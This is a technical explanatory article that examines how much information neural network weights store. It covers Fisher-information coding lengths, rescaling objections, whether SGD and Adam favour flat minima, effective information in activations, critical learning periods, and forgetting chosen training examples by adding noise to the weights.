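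$$\Sigma^*=\beta\left(H+\frac{\beta}{\lambda^2}I\right)^{-1}$$

and putting this back into the KL divergence gives the information:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|P)=\frac12\ln\left|H+\frac{\beta}{\lambda^2}I\right|+\frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda^2}{\beta}-\frac{k}{2}+\frac{\|w^*\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^*}{2\lambda^2}$$

Flat directions get the most noise, but the term β/λ² keeps that noise from exceeding the width of the prior P. If the network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly, Achille and colleagues replace the Hessian H with the Fisher matrix F, so they call this case Fisher information in the weights.

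Some factors of two here differ from those in the paper by Achille and colleagues. Its Proposition 2.5 omits the ½ from the expansion of the loss and arrives at Σ\* = (β/2)(H + βI/2λ²)⁻¹. This is the formula above with β/2 in place of β, so it gives the same curve, but each point is labelled with twice the β. Definition 3.1 of the same paper uses noise of βF⁻¹, as does the companion paper. This agrees with the derivation here when P is very wide.

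Equation 8 of the paper also has −k where the derivation gives −k/2, and this one is an error. It subtracts half a nat too much for every weight, so a weight that can be almost as noisy as P gets a negative KL divergence, which is impossible.

### One weight

Take a single weight with a trained value of 0.5, with β = 0.01 and λ = 1. If the curvature is 100, the best noise variance is 0.01/100.01, or a standard deviation of 0.01. The information is

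$$\frac12\left[0.25+0.0001+9.21-1\right]\approx 4.23\text{ nats}$$

or about 6.1 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the 9.21, which is minus the logarithm of the noise variance. The noise raises the expected loss by 0.005. Dividing β by ten divides this by ten as well, and adds 1.15 nats to the information.

If the curvature is 0.0001, the best standard deviation is 0.995, almost the full width of P. The weight then holds 0.125 nats, all of it from the weight's distance from zero (0.5²/2), even though replacing the weight with a random draw would barely change the loss. This is because Proposition 2.5 keeps Q centred on the trained value, whereas Definition 2.1 allows any Q. If the centre can move too, the best centre is about 0.005 and the information drops to almost zero. For the weight with curvature 100, moving the centre makes no visible difference.

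With many weights, the formula needs the determinant of a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which is infeasible to compute for a large network. Achille and colleagues computed the full Fisher matrix for a small three-layer network. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they reported only its trace, the sum of the diagonal. The trace is much easier to estimate, but it isn't a coding length. Two weights of 0.5 with curvatures 100 and 0.0001 have practically the same trace as two with curvature 50 each, but the first pair contains 4.4 nats of information and the second 7.8.

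### How much depends on the code

The width λ is a free choice, and the result changes with it. For the weight of 0.5 with β = 0.01:

| λ | Curvature 100 | Curvature 0.0001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.23 nats | 0.125 nats | 4.11 nats |
| 10 | 6.41 nats | 0.098 nats | 6.31 nats |
| 100 | 8.71 nats | 1.81 nats | 6.90 nats |

Specifying a weight to a given precision takes more information when P is wider. Once P is wide enough, each tenfold increase in λ adds about 2.3 nats per weight. An "uninformative" code that favours no value would need λ to go to infinity, but the information then goes to infinity too. The difference in information between the two weights approaches ½ ln(100/0.0001), or 6.91 nats.

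Achille and colleagues acknowledge this. In the limit, the best Q is still well defined, because adding a constant doesn't move the minimum, but the PAC-Bayes bound on test error becomes vacuous. Even a modest change in λ matters for the bound. Raising λ from 1 to 10 adds about 2.2 nats for each weight with curvature 100, or 2.2 million nats for a million such weights. The bound worked out earlier for 50,000 examples was already vacuous at 24,000 nats.

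For finite λ, one can reduce the problem by searching for a good width. The sender and the receiver agree on, say, 100 candidate widths, and the sender names the best one, which adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for the whole network. For the single weight with curvature 100, the best width is about 0.5 and the information is 3.91 nats. The search still assumes a bell curve centred on zero. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound, which Achille and colleagues cite as informative about test error, uses a Gaussian P centred on the network's random starting weights instead. In a toy model where Achille and colleagues could estimate both values, the best Gaussian code needed about a thousand times as many nats as the mutual information.

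### Directions with no curvature

A large network has many directions in weight space in which the Fisher information is exactly zero. Ten class probabilities that add up to one have nine free values, so each training image can contribute at most nine directions to the Fisher information matrix, and fifty thousand images can contribute at most 450,000. In a network with 11 million weights, the Fisher information is therefore zero in at least 10.5 million directions. This makes the matrix *singular*, so its determinant is zero and the logarithm of the determinant is minus infinity.

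The companion paper gives the information for very wide P as ½ ln|F| + ½k ln λ² plus a constant, which is undefined when F is singular. The formula for finite λ still works because it adds β/λ² in every direction, which keeps the determinant positive. In a direction with no curvature, the noise grows to the width of P.

But the formula also assumes that the loss is a quadratic function of the noise, which is reasonable only close to the trained weights. For example, a network with one ReLU unit and two weights outputs w₂·max(0, w₁x), so for positive inputs only the product of the weights matters. If the loss is 50(w₁w₂ − 1)², it is zero whenever the product is 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the curvature is 200 in the direction that raises both weights, and zero in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. With β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the formula gives 5.45 nats and adds noise of standard deviation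 1 in the flat direction, which doesn't raise the loss under the quadratic approximation. But moving one standard deviation in that direction changes the weights to 1.71 and 0.29, which lowers their product to 0.5 and raises the actual loss to 12.5.

The perfect solutions form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, but the noise spreads along a straight line that leaves the curve. Achille and colleagues require β to be small so that Q stays near the trained weights, but this doesn't help here because noise in a direction with zero curvature is as wide as P for every β. The formula therefore understates either the loss or the information, and methods made for singular models have to measure the actual shape of the region.

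### Rescaling a network

The same small network shows a more famous problem, which is that rescaling the weights can change the measured information without changing what the network computes. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, because a ReLU unit with ten times the input gives ten times the output. But with weights of 10 and 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives 56.4 nats instead of 5.45. About 49 of the extra nats come from the larger distance from zero and about 2 from the change in curvature.

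Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved this in general for the curvature. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of ReLU units by α and dividing the weights going out by α lowers the curvature with respect to the incoming weights by a factor of α² and raises it with respect to the outgoing weights by the same factor. A suitable α can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large. They were challenging the popular claim that networks generalise well because training finds flat minima. Any flat minimum has a sharp counterpart that computes the same function, so flatness as usually measured cannot explain generalisation. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not solve the problem, because this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network.

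They trace the confusion to Hinton and van Camp's argument. A KL divergence doesn't change if one transforms P and Q together, but flatness involves only one of them. In the example with two weights, the information rose because P stayed fixed while the weights were stretched, and it would have stayed the same if P had been stretched with them.

Achille and Soatto answered that they had shown only that flat minima have low information, and that the converse need not hold, so a sharp minimum that generalises does not contradict their result. This is logically correct, but it also means that sharpness alone does not show how much a network has stored. Their older code is a better answer, because with multiplicative noise only the noise relative to the weight's size matters. A weight of 0.5 with curvature 100 and a weight of 5 with curvature 1 tolerate the same percentage of noise, so they hold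 the same information under a log-uniform code. The drawback of this code is its arbitrary constant.

The emphasis on the curve gives another answer, which is to trust the curve's shape more than its height. In the example, dividing β by ten adds 1.15 nats both at weights of 1 and 1 and at weights of 10 and 0.1, so the two curves are parallel even though they are 51 nats apart. Changing λ also shifts the curve of a sharply curved weight without bending it. The shape still depends partly on the code, because a weight begins to hold appreciable information only when β falls below about λ² times its curvature, so making P ten times wider moves that point by a factor of 100. The PAC-Bayes bound also depends on the height, so without a meaningful value for the KL term there is no guarantee on test error.

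The rescaling objection does not apply to Definition 2.1 taken literally. The definition minimises over every possible Q, including those centred on rescaled copies of the network, so the result is the same whichever copy, or whichever other network, training happened to find. The minimum depends only on the data, the architecture, P and β, which fits the name Achille and colleagues give to C, the complexity of the task. To say anything about one particular network, one has to keep Q near its weights, and the rescaling objection then applies.

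### Measures that survive rescaling

Several researchers have tried to build the invariance into the measure. In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) used PAC-Bayes theory to define a form of flatness without the known dependence on scale, and pointed out that generalisation bounds based on the size of the weight matrices also have this dependence. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed another measure. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still described the general problem as unsolved, because rescaling neurons one at a time could change the metrics.

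Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, correct the KL divergence itself. If two sets of weights compute the same function, the sender can send whichever takes fewer nats. They multiply each hidden neuron's incoming weights by a factor specific to that neuron, divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, and look for the factors that minimize KL(Q‖P). When P is a Gaussian centred on zero, there is a single best set of factors, and an algorithm that adjusts one neuron at a time is guaranteed to reach it. In the network with weights of 10 and 0.1, this reduces the information from 56.4 nats to 6.9. The result is still above 5.45 nats because the noise is rescaled along with the weights and is no longer quite optimal.

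They tested the method on networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights trained on MNIST, and on one with about 5.2 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value, and the bound on test error fell to about half of its original value. Some bounds that had guaranteed nothing became meaningful.

Ideally, one would compare distributions over the products of weights along each path from input to output, together with the weights' signs, rather than over individual weights. Rescaling changes neither the products nor the signs. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the PAC-Bayes bound still holds for these distributions, and that their KL divergence is never larger than the one over individual weights. But products of Gaussian weights aren't Gaussian, and different paths share weights, so nobody can calculate this divergence except in toy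 cases.

Like rescaling, reordering the units of a hidden layer along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For a layer of 1,000 units, a code that treated all these orderings as one network could save up to ln(1000!), or about 5,900 nats. Adjusting the scale of each neuron provides none of this saving.

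## Does stochastic gradient descent limit how much is stored?

The definition of information in the weights applies to any network, however it was trained. But Achille and colleagues also argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps this information low, even though the loss contains no penalty for it. They say random errors in SGD push the weights from sharp minima into flat ones, where they hold less information about the training set. SGD does push weights towards flat minima in some settings, but in others this effect is absent or reversed, and there is little evidence that weights in flat minima hold less information.

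### Noise as a temperature

At each step, SGD moves the weights by the learning rate η times a slope estimated from B examples. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B. This makes training resemble a Langevin process, the motion of a particle that rolls downhill while heat pushes it in random directions. The temperature T is proportional to η/B, so quadrupling the batch size lowers it as much as dividing the learning rate by four. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, conjectured that SGD, like a Langevin process, concentrates on flat minima with a large volume.

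Heat eventually knocks the particle out of any valley. The Eyring-Kramers law gives the average time this takes, which Achille and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\frac{2\pi}{|\lambda_1(w^s)|}\exp\left[\frac{\mathcal F(w^s)-\mathcal F(w^*)}{T}\right],\qquad \mathcal F(w)=L(w)+\frac{T}{2}\ln|F(w)|$$

Here w\* is the minimum, wˢ is the lowest pass out of the valley, and λ₁ is the negative curvature at the pass. 𝓕 is the *free energy*, which adds to the loss L a term that grows with the determinant of the Fisher matrix F. A sharp minimum has a large determinant and so a high free energy, and the particle leaves it sooner. Over a long run, training would therefore behave as if it minimised 𝓕 instead of L. With a wide Gaussian code, ½ ln|F| is also the part of the information in the weights that depends on curvature, so T would play the same role as β, the penalty per nat.

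Suppose two one-weight minima with curvatures 100 and 1 lie on either side of the same pass. If their losses are equal, the particle stays ten times as long in the flat one at any temperature. If the sharp minimum's loss is lower by 0.01, the particle stays about 2,200 times as long there at T = 0.001, but 3.7 times as long in the flat one at T = 0.01. So under this law, a higher temperature favours flat minima only by reducing the effect of differences in loss.

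The law has a more basic problem in large networks, whose Fisher matrix is singular. This makes ln|F| minus infinity at every minimum, so the free energy cannot be used to rank the minima.

### Noise that depends on curvature

The law also assumes isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions. As Achille and colleagues acknowledge, SGD's noise is nothing like that. For the general case they point to Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, who start from the observation that near a minimum the covariance of the gradient noise is roughly the Hessian divided by B. The noise is therefore strongest in the most sharply curved directions. In a small network trained on MNIST, they found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices. Their escape time is

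$$\tau=\frac{2\pi}{c_p}\,e^{E},\qquad E=2\,\Delta L\cdot\frac{B}{\eta}\left[\frac{1-s}{c_p}+\frac{s}{c_m}\right]$$

ΔL is the height of the pass above the minimum. Along the escape route, cₘ is the curvature at the minimum and cₚ is the size of the negative curvature at the pass. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the route. The curvature of the minimum is inside the exponential, so it affects escape far more than it does under isotropic noise.

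This example uses the earlier curvatures of 100 and 1, with ΔL = 0.01, η = 0.1, s = ½ and a curvature of −1 at the pass. With batches of 100, SGD stays about 20,000 times as long in the flat minimum as in the sharp one, but it needs about 1.5 million steps to leave the sharp one. With batches of 50, the ratio drops to about 140, and SGD needs only about 10,000 steps to leave the sharp minimum.

So in this example the larger batch favours flat minima more strongly in the long run, but few training runs would last long enough to show it. Xie and colleagues likewise attribute the sharp minima found in large-batch training to a lack of time. Achille and colleagues treat both laws as favouring flatter minima at higher temperatures. That is reasonable for training runs of ordinary length, but it doesn't follow from the free energy, which describes the long-run preference.

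The extension also measures sharpness differently, by the curvature along the escape route instead of the determinant. Xie and colleagues therefore derive a strong preference for flat minima, but not the term (T/2) ln|F|. Their theorem assumes weak noise, a quadratic loss around each minimum and at the pass, and enough time for the weights to settle within a valley before they leave it. They confirmed the predicted dependence on batch size, learning rate and sharpness with a ten-dimensional test function and tiny networks, mostly of two layers and width 10, on four small datasets.

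Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested a more general free energy, U − TS, where U is the average training loss, T is a temperature and S is the entropy of the weights as SGD moves them. Under isotropic noise, this reduces to the formula of Achille and colleagues, because a flatter minimum lets the weights spread out more. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates, for 1.6 million steps each, and estimated the entropy from the distances between successive weight settings. For each learning rate, they then looked for a temperature at which that rate gave the lowest free energy of all the rates tried.

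In a network too small to fit all the training images, such a temperature existed over a wide range of learning rates and rose smoothly with the rate. A larger network behaved the same way at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature fell towards zero and it converged to a minimum of the loss. This happens because a network that fits every example has almost no gradient on any of them, so the gradients no longer vary between batches and the noise disappears. This complicates the argument of Achille and colleagues, who can replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix only when nearly all training examples are predicted correctly.

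The test is also fairly weak, since it compares SGD only with SGD at other learning rates. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) has a stronger theoretical result. For networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of their weights, it proves under four assumptions that the long-run distribution of SGD minimises U − TS among all distributions on a sphere of fixed radius. The temperature is proportional to the variance of the gradient noise, so it is also zero when there is no noise.

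### From flat minima to Shannon information

A flat minimum has low Fisher information, but the best possible code for the weights has a length equal to the Shannon mutual information I(w;D) between weights and training set. Achille and colleagues connect the two in Proposition 2.9. Suppose m numbers describe the training set, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to those numbers. Then

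$$I(w;D)\approx H(D)-\mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac12\ln\frac{(2\pi e\beta)^m}{|J^{\top}FJ|}\right]$$

where H(D) is the entropy of the possible training sets. (The paper has β in place of βᵐ, but its own proof leads to the version here.) The assumptions are:

- The training set can vary smoothly, for instance because the parameters of a generative model describe it.
- Given the weights, nearly all the probability falls on one training set, the one used.
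- The coding noise is Gaussian, with covariance βF⁻¹.
- A small change in the data changes F much less than it changes the weights.

In the formula, the information stored increases with how far the weights move when the data change and decreases with how much noise they tolerate. Suppose a single number, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, describes the training set, and training sets a single weight equal to it. With coding noise of standard deviation 0.01, the weight holds about 3.9 nats. It would hold 0.69 nats less if it moved only half as far for the same change in the data, or if F fell to a quarter of its value and J stayed the same. Achille and colleagues conclude that flatter minima and more stable training both reduce the Shannon information.

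But J usually changes when F does. Suppose a network's prediction is 2w in one region and w in another. F is four times as large in the first region, but the weight needs to move only half as far to fit a change in the data, so J²F is the same in both. In general, JᵀFJ stays the same under any smooth one-to-one reparameterization of the weights. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't apply to the result, but for the same reason, a flat minimum doesn't necessarily contain less information than a sharp one.

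The second assumption is also odd in an explanation of why a network forgets, because it requires the weights to identify the training set almost completely. If some change to the data leaves the weights unchanged, the determinant is zero and the formula gives minus infinity, although mutual information cannot be negative. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 154 million colour values and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the determinant would always be zero. A generative model with few parameters would avoid this, but the formula would then measure only the information about those parameters.

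### What the experiments measured

Achille and colleagues could calculate Shannon information only in a toy model with one weight, θ. Each training set consists of 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is itself drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model's prediction, φ(θ), should match the average of these numbers. They chose φ so that several values of θ give the same prediction, with the sharpest minima near θ = 0. As they reduced the batch size from 100, SGD ended further from the sharp region, and both the Fisher and the Shannon information fell. This supports the claim that noisier training favours flat minima, at least in a model with one weight.

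It supports Proposition 2.9 less well. At a minimum of the loss, φ(θ) equals the average of the data, so where φ is half as steep, θ has to move twice as far to match the same change in that average. J²F is therefore the same everywhere, and the formula predicts no drop in Shannon information. The drop probably has another cause. For example, SGD may end in fewer of the equivalent minima, which would lower the result because the calculation counts the choice among them as information. The calculation also uses 1/F as the variance of the coding noise, so it isn't an independent check on the Fisher information.

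The paper puts the Shannon information at about 4 nats and the information under the best Gaussian code at between 4,000 and 5,000. The second value is hard to believe. For a single weight to hold 4,000 nats under that code, the code would have to be e⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as wide as the noise. That ratio has more than 1,700 digits, and ordinary double-precision arithmetic can only handle about 308. The paper doesn't show the calculation, so the thousandfold gap is poor evidence of how loose Gaussian codes are.

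To test stability, Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits 2 to 9, and then to tell 0 from 1. They repeated the second stage with the same random seed after replacing one randomly chosen example with a copy of another. The two runs ended close together compared with the width of the valley, which suggests that the network had not memorised the replaced example. But they replaced only one example, the task was very easy, and they estimated the width from only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, projected onto a plane.

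The largest tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After 30 epochs, networks trained with smaller batches had a much lower Fisher trace. The trace was also lower for networks trained on fewer of the ten classes. Achille and colleagues take this as a sign that the trace reflects the content of the task. The definition uses the log-determinant rather than the trace, so these results are not coding lengths.

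Differences in confidence could explain both results more simply, because Fisher information falls as predictions become more confident. Training for 30 epochs on 50,000 images takes 30,000 steps with batches of 50 but only 3,000 with batches of 500, so the small-batch networks may have become more confident. Fewer classes make the task easier, which also raises confidence. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing networks at equal training loss.

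Achille and colleagues calculated the log-determinant for a small three-layer network learning to separate two classes of points in a plane. It rose during training as the boundary between the classes became more complex, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature. They suggest that the weights pass through a narrow, sharply curved bottleneck to learn a feature and then drift to a flatter region. In a talk, *Structure of Learning Tasks and the Information in the Weights*, Achille suggests that forgetting information about the training data may be a necessary part of learning. The bumps are compatible with this, but the log-determinant rose overall, so any pressure from SGD to reduce the information was weaker than the need to fit the data.

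### Do SGD and Adam prefer flat solutions?

Recent work suggests that SGD prefers flat minima only under some conditions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, of the solutions that SGD selects in multi-layer linear networks at small learning rates. In their analysis, SGD minimises the variation of the gradient between examples, which is the same as minimising sharpness only if all outputs have equally noisy labels. When the noise is unequal, SGD can move from a flat solution to a sharper one that fits equally well.

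For a two-layer network that has to copy two inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, the flattest solution has a sharpness of 8, and SGD selects it if the labels for both outputs are equally noisy. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a sharpness of about 19, and at a hundred times it gives about 146. This is consistent with the work of Xie and colleagues, who assume gradient noise proportional to the Hessian, which is exactly what equal label noise produces for squared error. Xu and colleagues note that earlier proofs that label noise leads to flat minima covered only networks with one output, where the noise cannot be unequal.

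They also found that unequal noise led to sharper solutions in ordinary nonlinear networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped, so the batch noise had caused it. They suggest that the noise is very unequal in language models, because a word like "the" is often easier to predict than a noun or verb. They leave open what happens at large learning rates.

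Most language models are trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove that Adam, like SGD, drifts towards flatter solutions once the training loss is small. With label noise, SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures of the individual weights, while Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of those curvatures.

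This difference affects coding length. Of the two pairs of weights with the same trace but different coding lengths, one had curvatures of 100 and 0.0001, and the other had curvatures of 50 each. SGD would not favour either pair, because their traces are the same. The sums of the square roots of the curvatures are about 10 and 14, so Adam would favour the first pair, which also has the shorter coding length. Li and colleagues found that Adam needed less data than SGD to recover the right inputs in sparse regression problems, where only a few inputs matter. Adam did not have this advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the simple solutions are low-rank matrices.

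Direct comparisons between SGD and Adam are hard to interpret. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), Adam reached a Fisher-weighted sharpness of about 227,000 on CIFAR-10, compared with 386,000 for SGD, and was slightly less accurate. But Adam's scaling changes the effective metric for measuring sharpness, so the lower number doesn't show that Adam found a flatter solution by that metric.

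Adam's bias towards sharper or flatter solutions can also reverse with batch size. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) examines the two settings that control how far back Adam averages past gradients and past squared gradients. By default, the average of squared gradients reaches much further back. Without batch noise, this pushes training towards sharper regions, and batch noise pushes the other way. The paper's approximate theory predicts that averaging squared gradients over a longer period favours flatter solutions when batches are small and sharper ones when batches are large. The change occurs at a batch size of about twice the "simple noise scale", which is the variance of the gradients of single examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

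They saw this reversal in a small transformer trained until it overfitted, and in a language model with 280 million weights trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any data. In the larger model they compared only two batch sizes at one peak learning rate. Rescaling the weights also changes the sharpness measure they used.

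## Where in the network does the information sit, and how much of it is used?

Achille and colleagues distinguish the information in the weights, which is about the training set, from the information in the activations, which is about the current input. Showing a trained classifier a new photograph does not change its weights, but its activations may contain detailed information about the photograph.

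A network's activations on new inputs should keep what matters for the label and ignore *nuisances*, such as lighting or camera angle, which change the image but carry no information about the label. Nobody can measure this on images that don't exist yet, but the weights can be inspected. The paper's main claim is that if the weights hold little information about the training set, the activations must ignore nuisances in new inputs.

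Achille and colleagues note, without citing a source, that one can reconstruct the original image from a classifier's last-layer activations. The task needs only a label, so these activations hold far more information than it requires. They therefore distinguish the information present in the activations from the information the network uses.

### Information that survives noise in the weights

They add Gaussian noise n to the trained weights w, with covariance βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher matrix. This is the coding noise for a very wide pre-distribution. If zₙ stands for a layer's activations when the network runs on an input x with these noisy weights, the *effective information* in the layer is

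$$I_{\text{eff},\beta}(x;z)=I(x;z_n)$$

For small β, this noise barely changes the network's outputs, so if it removes a feature of the image from the activations, the outputs cannot have depended much on that feature.

Suppose a network classifies photographs as day or night using two hidden units, one for brightness and one for redness, and the final layer ignores the redness unit. Anyone who reads the activations can recover the redness exactly. But the weight leading into that unit has no effect on the output, however much noise is added to it, so its Fisher information is zero. The effective information therefore includes the brightness but not the redness.

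Proposition 3.2 of the paper connects effective information to the Fisher information in the weights:

1. Add the noise n to the weights.
2. For small noise, the activations change by about J_w n, where J_w is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights.
3. For a given input, the activations therefore follow a Gaussian centred on their usual values, with covariance βJ_wF⁻¹J_wᵀ.
4. A small change δx in the input shifts the activations by J_x δx, where J_x is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. If this shift is smaller than the noise, nobody can detect it from the activations.

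The Fisher information that the activations carry about the input is then

$$F_{z|x}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,J_x^{\top}\left(J_wF^{-1}J_w^{\top}\right)^{-1}J_x$$

and, for an input made up of m numbers with entropy H(x), the effective information is

$$I_{\text{eff},\beta}(x;z)\approx H(x)-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac12\ln\frac{(2\pi e)^m}{|F_{z|x}|}\right]$$

The paper gives J_wFJ_wᵀ where this derivation gives (J_wF⁻¹J_wᵀ)⁻¹. With one weight and one activation, the paper's expression multiplies F by J_w² instead of dividing by it. The argument works with either expression because it needs only that the expression shrinks in proportion when all of F shrinks and the derivatives stay the same.

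A simple example is a single activation equal to x + b, where x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and b is a weight. If β = 0.01 and the Fisher information is 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the activation holds about 3.9 nats of effective information. If the Fisher information is only 1, the standard deviation rises to 0.1 and the activation holds about 1.6 nats.

Achille and Soatto had earlier proved that, among representations that keep everything relevant to the label, the one with the least information about the input is also the most invariant to nuisances. So if low Fisher information limits what the activations retain about the input, and they still determine the label, the information they lose must be about nuisances.

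The approximations require β to be small enough that the activations change linearly with the noise. They also require F to be invertible, which it isn't in a large network. A pre-distribution of finite width removes the need for F to be invertible, but the answer then depends on the width. If the weight into the redness unit is 5 and the pre-distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the noise is a fifth of the weight and the redness is still fairly easy to read, but at a standard deviation of 100 it is unreadable.

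The formula for effective information has the same weaknesses as the paper's formula for Shannon information. It assumes that the activations nearly determine the input, although the aim is to prove that they discard most of it. It also gives minus infinity if a layer has fewer activations than the input has dimensions. The proposition is better read as an argument about the direction of a trend than as a method of calculation.

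### Use, or a product of the noise?

Noise with covariance βF⁻¹ changes the outputs by the same amount in every direction of weight space, so the shape of the noise is not entirely arbitrary. Rescaling the weights changes J_w and F but leaves J_wF⁻¹J_wᵀ unchanged, so the rescaling objection does not apply to effective information, at least for small noise. It does apply to the formula printed in the paper. It also applies to the Fisher trace, so a network with a lower trace need not be more invariant.

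The result depends on the chosen amount of noise, though, and on how confident the network is. Suppose a two-class network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on every image. Doubling the weights and biases of the final layer raises this to 0.9999. The hidden activations and the network's decisions stay the same, but the Fisher information of the earlier weights falls to about 1/24 of its previous value. By the formula above, the effective information in the hidden layers falls by 1.6 nats for each number in the input.

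Effective information measures how much of the input the output probabilities depend on, at a tolerance the analyst sets. That is a sensible meaning of "use", but the amount depends on β. The paper's experiments measure Fisher and Shannon information in the weights, but not the effective information in a layer or a network's sensitivity to nuisances, so they do not test this definition.

### Which layers hold the information

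A kitten that cannot see properly with one eye early in life may never gain normal vision in that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers and used Fisher information to see which layers it involved.

In one experiment, an AllCNN network was trained on CIFAR-10 images that were first blurred, by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. It was then trained for another 160 epochs on sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A blur lasting 40 epochs did the most harm around epoch 30, and little or none late in training.

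Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels caused no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did cause lasting harm, but less than blurring them. The researchers attribute this difference to noise conveying nothing about natural images, while blurred images lead the network to learn, wrongly, that natural images have no fine detail. The effect also appeared in a ResNet and in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, as well as with a constant learning rate and with Adam. It was stronger in deeper networks.

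In a ResNet trained on sharp images, the Fisher trace rose steeply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, while accuracy was still improving slightly. An approximate log-determinant of the Fisher matrix followed the same pattern. The trace peaked around the time when blurring did the most damage. In a network first trained on blurred images, the trace rose higher than in the network trained on sharp images and stayed higher after the blur ended. The researchers suggest that this network had to memorise labels it could not predict from the blurred images.

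For the comparison between layers they went back to AllCNN:

- With sharp images throughout, most of the Fisher information was in layers 3 to 5.
- With blur until epoch 100, layers 6 and 7 held more of it, and this did not change when the images became sharp.
- When the blur ended earlier, layer 6 quickly lost information and the middle layers gained some.
- Upside-down images left the distribution among layers unchanged, while random noise shifted it towards the lower layers.

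Achille, Rovere and Soatto call this ability to redistribute information "Information Plasticity", and argue that the critical period ends when the network loses it.

The layer comparison is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy. The AllCNN used here has batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range. Doubling a normalised layer's weights therefore leaves its output unchanged but divides its Fisher trace by four, so a layer's share of the total trace can change because its weights grow or shrink. The late fall in the total trace could also come from more confident predictions.

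A layer's share of the information also doesn't show what that information is about. In the Fisher analysis, blurring the training images hardly changed the amount of information in the lowest layers. But plots of the first layer's filters showed that a network whose training images stayed blurred for too long had only smooth filters and never learned to detect fine detail.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) examined this content more directly. The experimenters split each CIFAR-10 image into left and right parts and fed them into separate pathways that merged later. They blurred only the right part at first, then trained for 180 more epochs with both parts sharp. Even when the blurring had been brief, the units encoded information only about the left part, although the right part would have helped by then. The permanent impairment was again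 worse in deeper networks.

### Removing information about chosen examples

If we knew which weights hold information about particular training images, we could damage those weights and leave the others alone. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried this in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* by adding noise to the weights. By their standard, the method succeeds only if no one who inspects the weights afterwards can tell whether the network ever trained on the chosen images.

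They compare the distribution of the noisy weights with the distribution from training without the chosen images and adding the same kind of noise. The KL divergence between these distributions limits what any calculation on the weights could reveal about those images. To estimate it, they train one network with the images and one without, from the same random seed. If Δ is the difference between their weights and Σ is the covariance of the noise, the divergence is ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. More noise hides the difference better but raises the loss on the images the network should remember.

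If the direction of Δ is unknown, the best compromise is noise with a covariance proportional to B^(−1/2), where B is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining images. Golatkar and colleagues replace B with F, the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for those images. The standard deviation of the noise should then vary as F^(−1/4), but they found that F^(−1/2) worked better, which gives the noise the same shape as the coding noise, whose covariance is βF⁻¹. A weight with a ten-thousandth of the Fisher information of another then gets noise 100 times as wide, instead of ten times. A "variational" version of the method uses gradient descent to make the noise as large as possible while limiting the loss on the remaining images.

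They first trained a small AllCNN on CIFAR-100, then on CIFAR-10, and made it forget either 100 images from one class or the entire class. The table gives the average percentage of errors over three runs.

| | Chosen images | Other training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| *100 images:* trained without them | 19.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Fisher noise | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
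| Variational noise | 6.3 | 8.8 | 20.9 |
| *Whole class:* trained without it | 100 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| Fisher noise | 100 | 2.6 | 23.7 |
| Variational noise | 100 | 2.3 | 22.8 |

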